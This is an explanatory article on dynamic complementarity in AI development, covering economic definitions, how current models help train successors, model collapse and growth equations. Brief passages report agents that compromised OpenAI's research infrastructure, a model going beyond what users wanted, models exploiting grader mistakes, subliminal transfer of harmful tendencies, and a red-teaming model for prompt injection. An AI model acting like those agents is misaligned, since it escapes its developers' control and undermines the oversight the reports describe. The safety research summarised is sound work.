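# Dynamic complementarity between current and future AI systems, and the pace of AI progress

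## What is dynamic complementarity, and how does it apply to AI?

Dynamic complementarity, a term from the economics of child development, means that earlier investment raises the return on later investment. For example, a child who learns many words at two gets more out of a reading lesson at five. Economists use the idea to explain why money spent on young children seems to achieve more than the same amount spent on teenagers.

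The development of artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar structure. A company puts researchers, data and computing power into a new system. The finished system then writes code, runs experiments and prepares training data for the people who build its successor, and an hour of their work may achieve more than before. Writers on AI usually call this a feedback loop or recursive self-improvement. The economic concept is more precise, which helps to distinguish the claim that AI helps to build better AI from the claim that AI progress will therefore keep speeding up. The two are easily confused, but AI could help to build better AI for decades while the growth rate of its capability fell.

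### Origin and definitions

Cunha, Heckman and Lochner (2006), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Life Cycle Skill Formation*, described the growth of skill in childhood as a multiplier process, in which the skills of one stage help to produce those of the next. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, named part of that process "dynamic complementarity". They were trying to reconcile several findings. Ability gaps between richer and poorer children open before school starts. Programmes for disadvantaged young children bring high returns and remedial programmes for disadvantaged adolescents bring low ones, yet the early gains shrink without follow-up. Earlier economic models could not produce this pattern because they treated childhood as a single period, which made spending at age three a perfect substitute for spending at age fifteen.

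The fullest definitions come from Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*. Write K(t) for the stock of skill at time t and I(t) for the investment at that time. Both go into the next stock through a production function f, which may itself change as the child grows:

K(t+1) = f(K(t), I(t))

*Self-productivity* means that a larger stock today makes for a larger stock tomorrow, whatever anyone invests:

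∂K(t+1) / ∂K(t) > 0

*Static complementarity* means that a larger existing stock raises the marginal product of investment at the same time. (The marginal product is the extra stock that one more unit of investment yields.)

∂²K(t+1) / ∂K(t)∂I(t) > 0

*Dynamic complementarity* connects investments at two different dates. More investment at time t raises the marginal product of investment j periods later:

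∂²K(t+j+1) / ∂I(t)∂I(t+j) > 0, for j > 0

The literature is not consistent here. In 2007 Cunha and Heckman attached the name "dynamic complementarity" to the derivative that the 2025 paper calls static complementarity. The two are closely related, as the chain rule shows:

dynamic complementarity = (marginal product of investment at t) × (carry-over from t+1 to t+j) × (static complementarity at t+j)

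Carry-over is self-productivity compounded over the periods between the early and later lessons. Because the terms multiply, dynamic complementarity disappears if any one of them is zero. The early lesson may have taught nothing, the child may have forgotten it, or earlier knowledge may not help with the later lesson. Dynamic complementarity also requires the child to learn faster from later investment, and lessons at age two could leave a child knowing more at five without having this effect.

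Heckman and colleagues tested the idea on China REACH, a randomised trial of home visits with more than 1,500 young children in 111 villages in Gansu province. In the treated villages, a visitor came for an hour a week and taught each family the lesson set for its child's age. Children joined at different ages, so children of the same age had received different amounts of teaching. In a summary of the results, *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who had started later learned more slowly. The effect appeared among children of low and normal ability but not among the most able, who had mostly mastered the material before each level began. Complementarity can therefore hold over one range of skill but not another, and a test that is too easy will not detect it.

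Economists have also described related mechanisms outside child development. Paul Milgrom, Yingyi Qian and John Roberts argued in 1991 that when activities complement each other, growth in one raises the return on expanding the rest, so a change that has begun tends to continue. They called this momentum. In *Dynamic Complementarities*, Cooper and Johri applied the term to business cycles, arguing that past economic activity builds up human and organisational capital, which raises current productivity. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg wrote in 1995 about general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, which spread widely, keep improving and make research more productive in the industries that use them. Progress in those industries then raises the return on improving the technology. This feedback is more direct with AI because AI research is itself one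 of the industries that use AI.

### Carrying the definitions over to AI

For AI, the stock is the capability of the systems that developers can use. The investment is the researchers' labour, computing power ("compute") and data that go into research and training during a period. Self-productivity means that better systems this year lead to better systems next year at any given level of investment. Static complementarity means that a better coding model raises how much an extra researcher or batch of chips adds this year. Dynamic complementarity means that spending on a model in 2025 raises the marginal product of spending in 2026.

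The chain-rule formula gives three conditions for this. The money spent in 2025 must have produced a more capable system. Something from that system must survive into 2026, whether the model itself or code, data and methods. Whatever survives must make research in 2026 more productive.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) divides AI development in nearly the same way. Its "recursive gain" is the delayed boost that capability gives to research productivity, and "operational closure" describes how well that boost survives evaluation, training and deployment. Closure can be high even when people are involved, as in a laboratory whose staff check and integrate AI-written work efficiently. A highly autonomous workflow has low closure if its outputs keep failing evaluation.

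The framework suits AI in that Heckman and colleagues do not require the stock of skills to have the same units in every period, or even to consist of the same skills. A model that completes lines of code differs in kind from a later one that runs experiments, much as a toddler's vocabulary differs from a teenager's reasoning.

The analogy is loose in other respects. A child's skill belongs to one child, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a trained model, so the useful stock depends on both the model's capability and the number of chips available to run it. Rivals can also learn from a company's published papers, open models and product outputs, so dynamic complementarity may be strong for the whole field but weak for the firm that paid for the investment. Finally, a child keeps building on the skills they already have, whereas developers often train a new model from scratch,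 and much of the previous model's contribution is helping them develop the new one.

Dynamic complementarity is also harder to test in AI than in child development. Researchers could compare children who had started China REACH at different ages. A laboratory can withhold AI tools from some of its staff for a few weeks, but nobody can repeat 2026 with 2023's models to measure how much less progress the same spending would have produced.

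### Why larger gains need not mean faster growth

A small example shows how little dynamic complementarity implies by itself. Suppose that

next stock = stock + investment × √stock

and that the stock starts at 1, with an investment of 1 in every period.

| Period | Stock at the start | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 3 | 3.41 | 1.85 | 54% |
| 4 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 44% |

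The first period's investment makes the second period's more productive, so the two are complementary. Without the first period's investment, the stock would still be 1 at the start of the second period, and a unit of investment would then add 1. With it, the same unit adds 1.41. Each gain is larger than the last, so progress appears to speed up if measured by the gains alone. But the gains grow proportionally more slowly than the stock, so the growth rate falls towards zero. If the gain were proportional to the stock, the stock would double every period. The growth rate rises only if the gain increases more than in proportion to the stock.

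Acceleration does not require dynamic complementarity either, at least with human labour. If AI systems did research alongside people without affecting their work, one more human researcher would add exactly as much as before. There would be no complementarity with human labour, yet the systems' own contribution could grow at any speed, though it would still depend on chips. Dynamic complementarity therefore depends on the type of investment, since AI could raise the marginal product of compute while lowering that of human researchers.

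### Two other meanings of complementarity

Studies of people working with AI use "complementarity" to describe how well the two perform together. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, from strong complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Both terms compare performance, and neither implies anything about the return on future investment. The paper also considers effects over time, some of which are negative. For instance, designers who saw AI-generated examples tended to fixate on them and explored fewer alternatives.

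In production theory, two inputs are strong complements when neither can easily replace the other. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that AI is a complement in this sense to high-skilled labour combined with equipment. Within AI research, strong complementarity can slow the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress. If every idea needs an experiment, a laboratory with abundant automated researchers and a fixed number of chips soon gains little from improving those researchers. The same complementarity makes chips more valuable as AI becomes more capable.

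### Measuring the parts

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. In the square-root example, the elasticity of the gain with respect to the stock is one half, because a stock that is one per cent larger yields a gain about half a per cent larger. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If one per cent more capability leads to 0.5 per cent more research, and one per cent more research speeds up improvement by 0.8 per cent, then one per cent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.4 per cent.

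*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute that developers need to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The measure is narrow, because predicting text as well as GPT-2 is far from doing useful work, and a method that saves compute at one scale may save more or less at another.

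Compute has three uses. *Training compute* goes into the final run that produces a model, *experimental compute* into the trial runs researchers use to find out what works, and *inference compute* into running finished models, including those that do research. The final runs can be a small part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest.

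Capability is the hardest of these quantities to measure. A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, covers a narrow range of skill and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. According to the research group Epoch AI, its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses results from several models on the same benchmarks to estimate the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together. Examiners do much the same when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Doing well on hard benchmarks therefore raises a model's score more.

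The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is based on how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two measures. The ECI can draw on many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as working time, but this also makes it harder to interpret. It also shares the flaws of its benchmarks. Developers can tune models to the tests, and a model that excels in only a narrow area may get a low score.

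The choice of scale can determine whether complementarity appears to exist. If we record the logarithm of the stock in the square-root example, the gains become 0.69, 0.53 and 0.43. The second investment adds 0.53, but it would have added 0.69 without the first. On this scale, early investment *lowers* the return on later investment, although the process hasn't changed. This matters for the ECI, which behaves rather like a logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues note that equal multiples of training compute have added roughly equal numbers of points. Linear growth in the index is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the compute that a developer would have needed with old methods.

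Heckman and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing how quickly children master the same material, which doesn't require a common scale of skill. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency by the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Any rescaling of capability changes both elasticities but not their product.

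### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement", the dominant phrase in writing about AI, has no such exact definition. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the phrase. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects dozens of passages on the subject since Good, with thresholds that range from a speed-up inside AI companies to infinite output in finite time. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses AI risk, sorts current usage into three meanings: any feedback from AI capability to AI development, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and fully autonomous development.

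Because of this disagreement, OpenAI and Anthropic described much the same situation differently in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defined recursive self-improvement as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and reported early signs of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and concluded that "we are not there yet". By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) was treating recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from "progress toward" it to "full" recursive self-improvement. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's essay, has also separated a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds. The prosaic version is the closest to dynamic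 complementarity.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a different and stricter test. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, including work by machines. A laboratory that doubled its pace by using ten times as much machine labour for each improvement would meet OpenAI's June definition but fail Sunehag's. Sunehag accepts that progress can accelerate in such a case, as long as the supply of machine labour grows fast enough.

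Technical papers use the term even more broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the language of self-improvement applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they have generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. These activities differ in what they pass on to later systems. If a model corrects a draft but keeps no record of the correction, nothing carries over to its successor, so there is no dynamic complementarity, however good the corrected draft is.

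Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term. They use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that the growth of AI capability speeds up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, and reserve *intelligence explosion* for capability that tends to infinity in finite time. On these definitions, Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", because machines could take over all AI research and still produce neither result if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough or some other input ran short.

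## How do today's AI systems help to build the next ones?

Developers now use existing models at almost every stage of making a new one, from writing the first code to testing the finished product. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Models now cover more of the process than they used to.

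Some of these uses matter more than others for the pace of progress. Some only make the next model slightly cheaper or better, while others make further improvements easier to find. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. If a developer makes training one per cent cheaper, every later run that uses the same code is one per cent cheaper too, which is strictly a small case of dynamic complementarity. But the saving stays at one per cent, and the developer has to look for the next one from scratch. A tool that finds such savings can be used again on the next model.

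### Ideas, code and experiments

Developing a new model starts with people deciding what to try, and existing AI systems contribute least to this step. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) by phase of research. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and monitoring of runs grew noticeably over the following months, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. A review of the company by METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

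Models do far more of the coding. An engineer describes a change, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. A second copy of the model can then look for mistakes. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Much of what a coding agent writes has only a one-time benefit. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousandfold, a clean-up that Anthropic can do only once. But a good agent makes every later project easier because it can be used again.

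Researchers also lose a lot of time to experiments that crash for reasons unrelated to the idea they are testing. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

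An agent that can diagnose crashes clearly makes the next experiment easier to run, whatever its subject, and puts idle chips back to work sooner. It still needs supervision, since people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Saving hours also doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because researchers may then have to wait for chips or for someone to review the results.

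Models have also begun to help monitor the final training run. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors. 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, citing Axios, says it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant part in overseeing training. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6 Astra* attributes a similar account to Aidan Clark, a vice-president at OpenAI. On a cluster of that size, one hour of unnoticed failure wastes more than eleven years of a single processor's time. Catching such failures sooner saves computing time on each new run, and the saving grows with the size of the cluster.

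### Low-level code

Every model runs on kernels, small programs that carry out basic operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular type of chip. As Clark explains in *Automating AI Research*, kernels determine how efficiently a developer can use its chips to train and run models. Writing kernels is unusually well suited to automation because a machine can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) uses such tests to evolve kernels automatically.

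The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person must first supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code, with the faster Gemini Flash producing many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro producing fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs, scores them and stores the best. It keeps the stored programs varied so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach, and uses stored programs as examples in the next round of prompts.

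One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries made a kernel in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an existing model had sped up the training of its successors. The two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by no more than that. The chip limits the gain further, because a kernel that already runs at 80 per cent of the hardware's peak speed can become at most 1.25 times faster.

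AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. This gain is large but again fixed in size, and it helps to build the next model only to the extent that Google uses the recovered compute for AI research.

Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This figure is less precise than a measured speedup of one kernel, but it may be more important, because speeding up a kernel that is near its limit is a one-time gain. New chips and new model designs need new kernels, so the saving in effort recurs, and it should grow as the Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve improve. It also raises the return on all the work that depends on new kernels.

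Laboratory tests can make speed-ups look more valuable than they are in production. With each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The models' improvement is real, but code that can run 52 times faster was far from its limit to begin with. Large developers have good reason to tune their production code before they give it to an AI system, which leaves gains more like Gemini's 1 per cent.

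### Training data and grading

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Developers use existing models to produce training material for both stages.

Today's AI systems can help select better text for pre-training. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 3 to rate nearly half a million web pages for educational value. They trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), keeping about 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the selected text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same amount of text from the original collection.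 Each selection is a one-time gain, but the method costs little to repeat, and a better model can give better ratings.

Post-training once depended heavily on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human work in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model first used a short list of written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained on the rewritten answers. Next it produced pairs of answers, and an AI model picked the one in each pair that better fitted the principles. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness.

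AI feedback raises the return on later work in two ways. Each new model needs fresh judgments of its own answers, and an AI grader can supply them for far less than people charge. A more capable grader can also assess answers that are harder to judge, so improvement in one generation widens the range of tasks the next can practise on. But a model in training learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including answers the grader scores highly by mistake.

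Newer systems also write the exercises. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an agent that built practice environments for tasks such as planning a trip under many constraints. For each environment, the agent gathered data into a database, wrote tools to search it, set a task, and wrote a solution and a program to check other solutions. It then made the task progressively harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. Practice in them improved the model's results on separate tests of tool use.

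Impossible tasks are discarded because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, and an impossible task produces none. Tasks the model always completes don't help either, because there are no failed attempts to compare with the successful ones. A batch of environments therefore stops being useful once models master it, but the ability to make new environments remains and improves with the models. That ability depends on the checking program, and checking is much easier for a travel plan with explicit constraints than for, say, the quality of a research idea.

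### Teaching and testing other models

Developers can also train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school pupils. The same starting model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

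Distilled models usually remain weaker than the models they are trained to imitate, so distillation does little by itself to advance the most capable systems. It helps later research indirectly, by producing cheap models that can filter data and grade answers in quantities that would cost too much with a large model.

In July 2026 OpenAI went further and let GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, run the post-training of Luna, the smallest model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt", asking it to find suitable training settings, choose processors, start the training script and check that everything was working. An OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

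Jason Liu, another employee, soon explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol's task was to adapt them to Luna and run the job, not to invent a training recipe. Liu still called this "a huge deal", because it would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. If his estimate is right, Sol saved about four weeks of one person's work. The saving can recur whenever OpenAI adapts a tested recipe to another model, so it raises the return on later research. But Luna is less capable than Sol, so this is not an example of a system building a better successor.

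Devising a recipe is harder. Clark describes PostTrainBench, which compares small open models post-trained by AI systems with the versions released by the models' human developers. In spring 2026 the best systems achieved about half of the human improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3 per cent on a lighter version of the test, up from 38.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the whole family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Four months later, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model to reach that threshold.

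Today's AI systems may also help by directly editing other models. Xataka's *La llegada de las IA con "automejora recursiva"* reports that, in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-6 Astra improved a small Alibaba model's arithmetic by changing about 128,000 of its 800 million parameters (0.016 per cent), without any retraining. If the method worked on large models, developers could repair some faults without paying for another training run, but so far it has been shown for only one repair to one very small model.

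Models also test one another before and after release. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. GPT-Red looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page that trick a model into disobeying its user. OpenAI used it to measure how well the GPT-5.6 models resist such attacks. A tester like this can be reused and improves with more training, whereas a fixed list of known attacks loses its value once models learn to resist them.

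### Chips

AI systems also help to design hardware. A chip contains many blocks of memory and logic, and engineers must decide where to put them. Placing connected blocks close together shortens the wires and saves power, but crowding them leaves too little room for the wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a system, later named AlphaChip, that treats the problem as a game. The system places one block at a time on a grid. At the end it receives a score for wire length and crowding, which it uses to improve its strategy.

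AlphaChip trains on older chip designs before it lays out a new one, so what it learns from one chip helps with the next. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that engineers had used it on three successive generations of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. In the first generation, it placed 10 blocks, with wiring 3.2 per cent shorter than human experts achieved. In the third, it placed 25 blocks, with wiring 6.2 per cent shorter.

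Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reimplemented it and found that older optimisation methods and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that this version had not first been trained on earlier designs and had used far less compute. The earlier training matters because without it AlphaChip would have to start afresh on each chip. Google's use of the layouts in real products shows that they work, but not how much better they are than layouts from the best conventional software.

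AlphaEvolve works on a different part of the design, the circuits. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that it has since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a chip's fast memory should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. As with kernels, an improved circuit is a one-time improvement, but the faster design process also helps with later designs. A better chip makes every kind of later AI research cheaper, but only after it has been manufactured and installed, which is slow.

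### What else gets passed on

When AI models generate training data for later models, the later models can inherit their faults. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

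This *model collapse* begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. A sample of 1,000 documents from the model has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of omitting the fact. If it does, and the next model learns only from that sample, the fact is lost to all later generations. Common material survives, so the text becomes less varied with each generation. Real models also add errors of their own, which their successors then learn as if they were true.

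The model collapse result depends on discarding the original data, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the old data in each generation and adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Keeping all the data limited the error to at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. The newest batch makes up a smaller share of the collection each time, so the errors that successive generations add shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum is finite. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

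Filtering is a second defence against model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse by selecting the better outputs. The verifier adds information that the generator lacked. For example, a program can run a piece of generated code and reject it if it fails. Much of the AI-generated data used in post-training goes through this kind of check.

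Neither defence makes synthetic data harmless. *Strong Model Collapse*, from an overlapping group of researchers, shows that in some statistical settings even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Models can avoid getting worse from one generation to the next and still perform less well than they might have with the same amount of good human data.

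Some traits can also pass from one model to another through filtered data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a model favour owls and had it write only number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. A tendency towards harmful behaviour spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, because the numbers carried a pattern that only a closely related model would pick up. This gives some protection to developers who train a new model from scratch, but not to those who derive several models from one base.

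Clark worries that small failures of alignment, meaning failures to make a system behave as its developers intend, could compound in a similar way. If a technique preserves 99.9 per cent of the intended behaviour in each generation, about 95 per cent remains after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. At four models a year, 500 generations would take 125 years, so the second figure matters only if AI systems make the cycle much shorter. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. This assumption matters more, because people may be slow to notice a fault that the models doing the grading and testing share.

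Agents that help with research can also damage or delay it. OpenAI found Sol more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, though Sol rarely did so. This matters more when a model sets up another model's training than when it answers questions. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

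## When does the help from AI make progress speed up by itself?

A coding agent or an AI grader can make the next model easier to build without making progress accelerate. Progress accelerates only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Growth economists model this with a simple equation, and adding AI to it gives a threshold. Above the threshold, AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Below it, AI can still make progress much faster, but the pace lasts only as long as the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing.

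### Good's argument and its gap

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. His argument for an intelligence explosion starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the argument in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

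The premises imply a series of machines, each better than the one before, but they don't determine how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The series never ends, but every machine in it is less than 22 per cent better than the first. Or suppose every machine is 10 per cent better than its predecessor but takes twice as long to design. Capability then rises without limit, but more and more slowly.

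Yudkowsky cites a premise that would fill part of the gap, the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The steps then can't shrink, but each one could still take a long time. If each step adds 10 per cent and takes a year, capability keeps growing at a steady 10 per cent a year, without an explosion.

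An explosion also requires the design time to fall. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than the last and works 10 per cent faster. If the first design takes a year, the next takes 0.91 years and the one after that 0.83. The design times for infinitely many generations add up to 11 years.

Yudkowsky also describes the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work done. In this case, a machine that does a million units of work gains about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 adds roughly 0.00001. All of these cases are consistent with Good's premises, so choosing between them requires a claim about how much easier or harder improvements become to make as they accumulate.

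### The research equation

Economists had to make such a claim about technology in general. In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have brought ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, gives its research equation in a simple form:

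new ideas per year = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the stock. If φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive, as the microscope did for biologists. If φ is negative, the easier discoveries have already been made, so each researcher discovers less.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

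growth rate of A = δ × L × A^(φ − 1)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate if φ is below one, stays constant if φ equals one, and rises if φ is above one. Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency.

Under the equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year in every case.

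| φ | Does earlier research make later researchers more productive? | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to about 3.4 years even over infinitely many doublings, so the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas at that date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type II" growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. Writers who predict a technological singularity may have either in mind. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in a Type II explosion the equation must stop holding before the date it gives. How far progress will have gone by then can't be worked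 out from the Type II result alone.

### Why complementarity is not enough

In this equation, one more researcher adds δ × A^φ ideas a year. Earlier research raises A, and ideas in this model never wear out. So whenever φ is above zero, earlier research raises the marginal product of later research, which is dynamic complementarity. But the growth rate rises only if φ is above one. If φ is between zero and one, the growth rate falls despite the complementarity. The square-root example at the start was such a case, with φ equal to one half.

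The first condition is about the number of new ideas, and the second is about percentage growth. One more researcher adds δ × A^(φ − 1) to the *growth rate*, and this contribution increases with A only if φ is above one. Self-sustaining acceleration in this model is therefore dynamic complementarity measured on a logarithmic scale, which is a much stronger requirement than the first condition.

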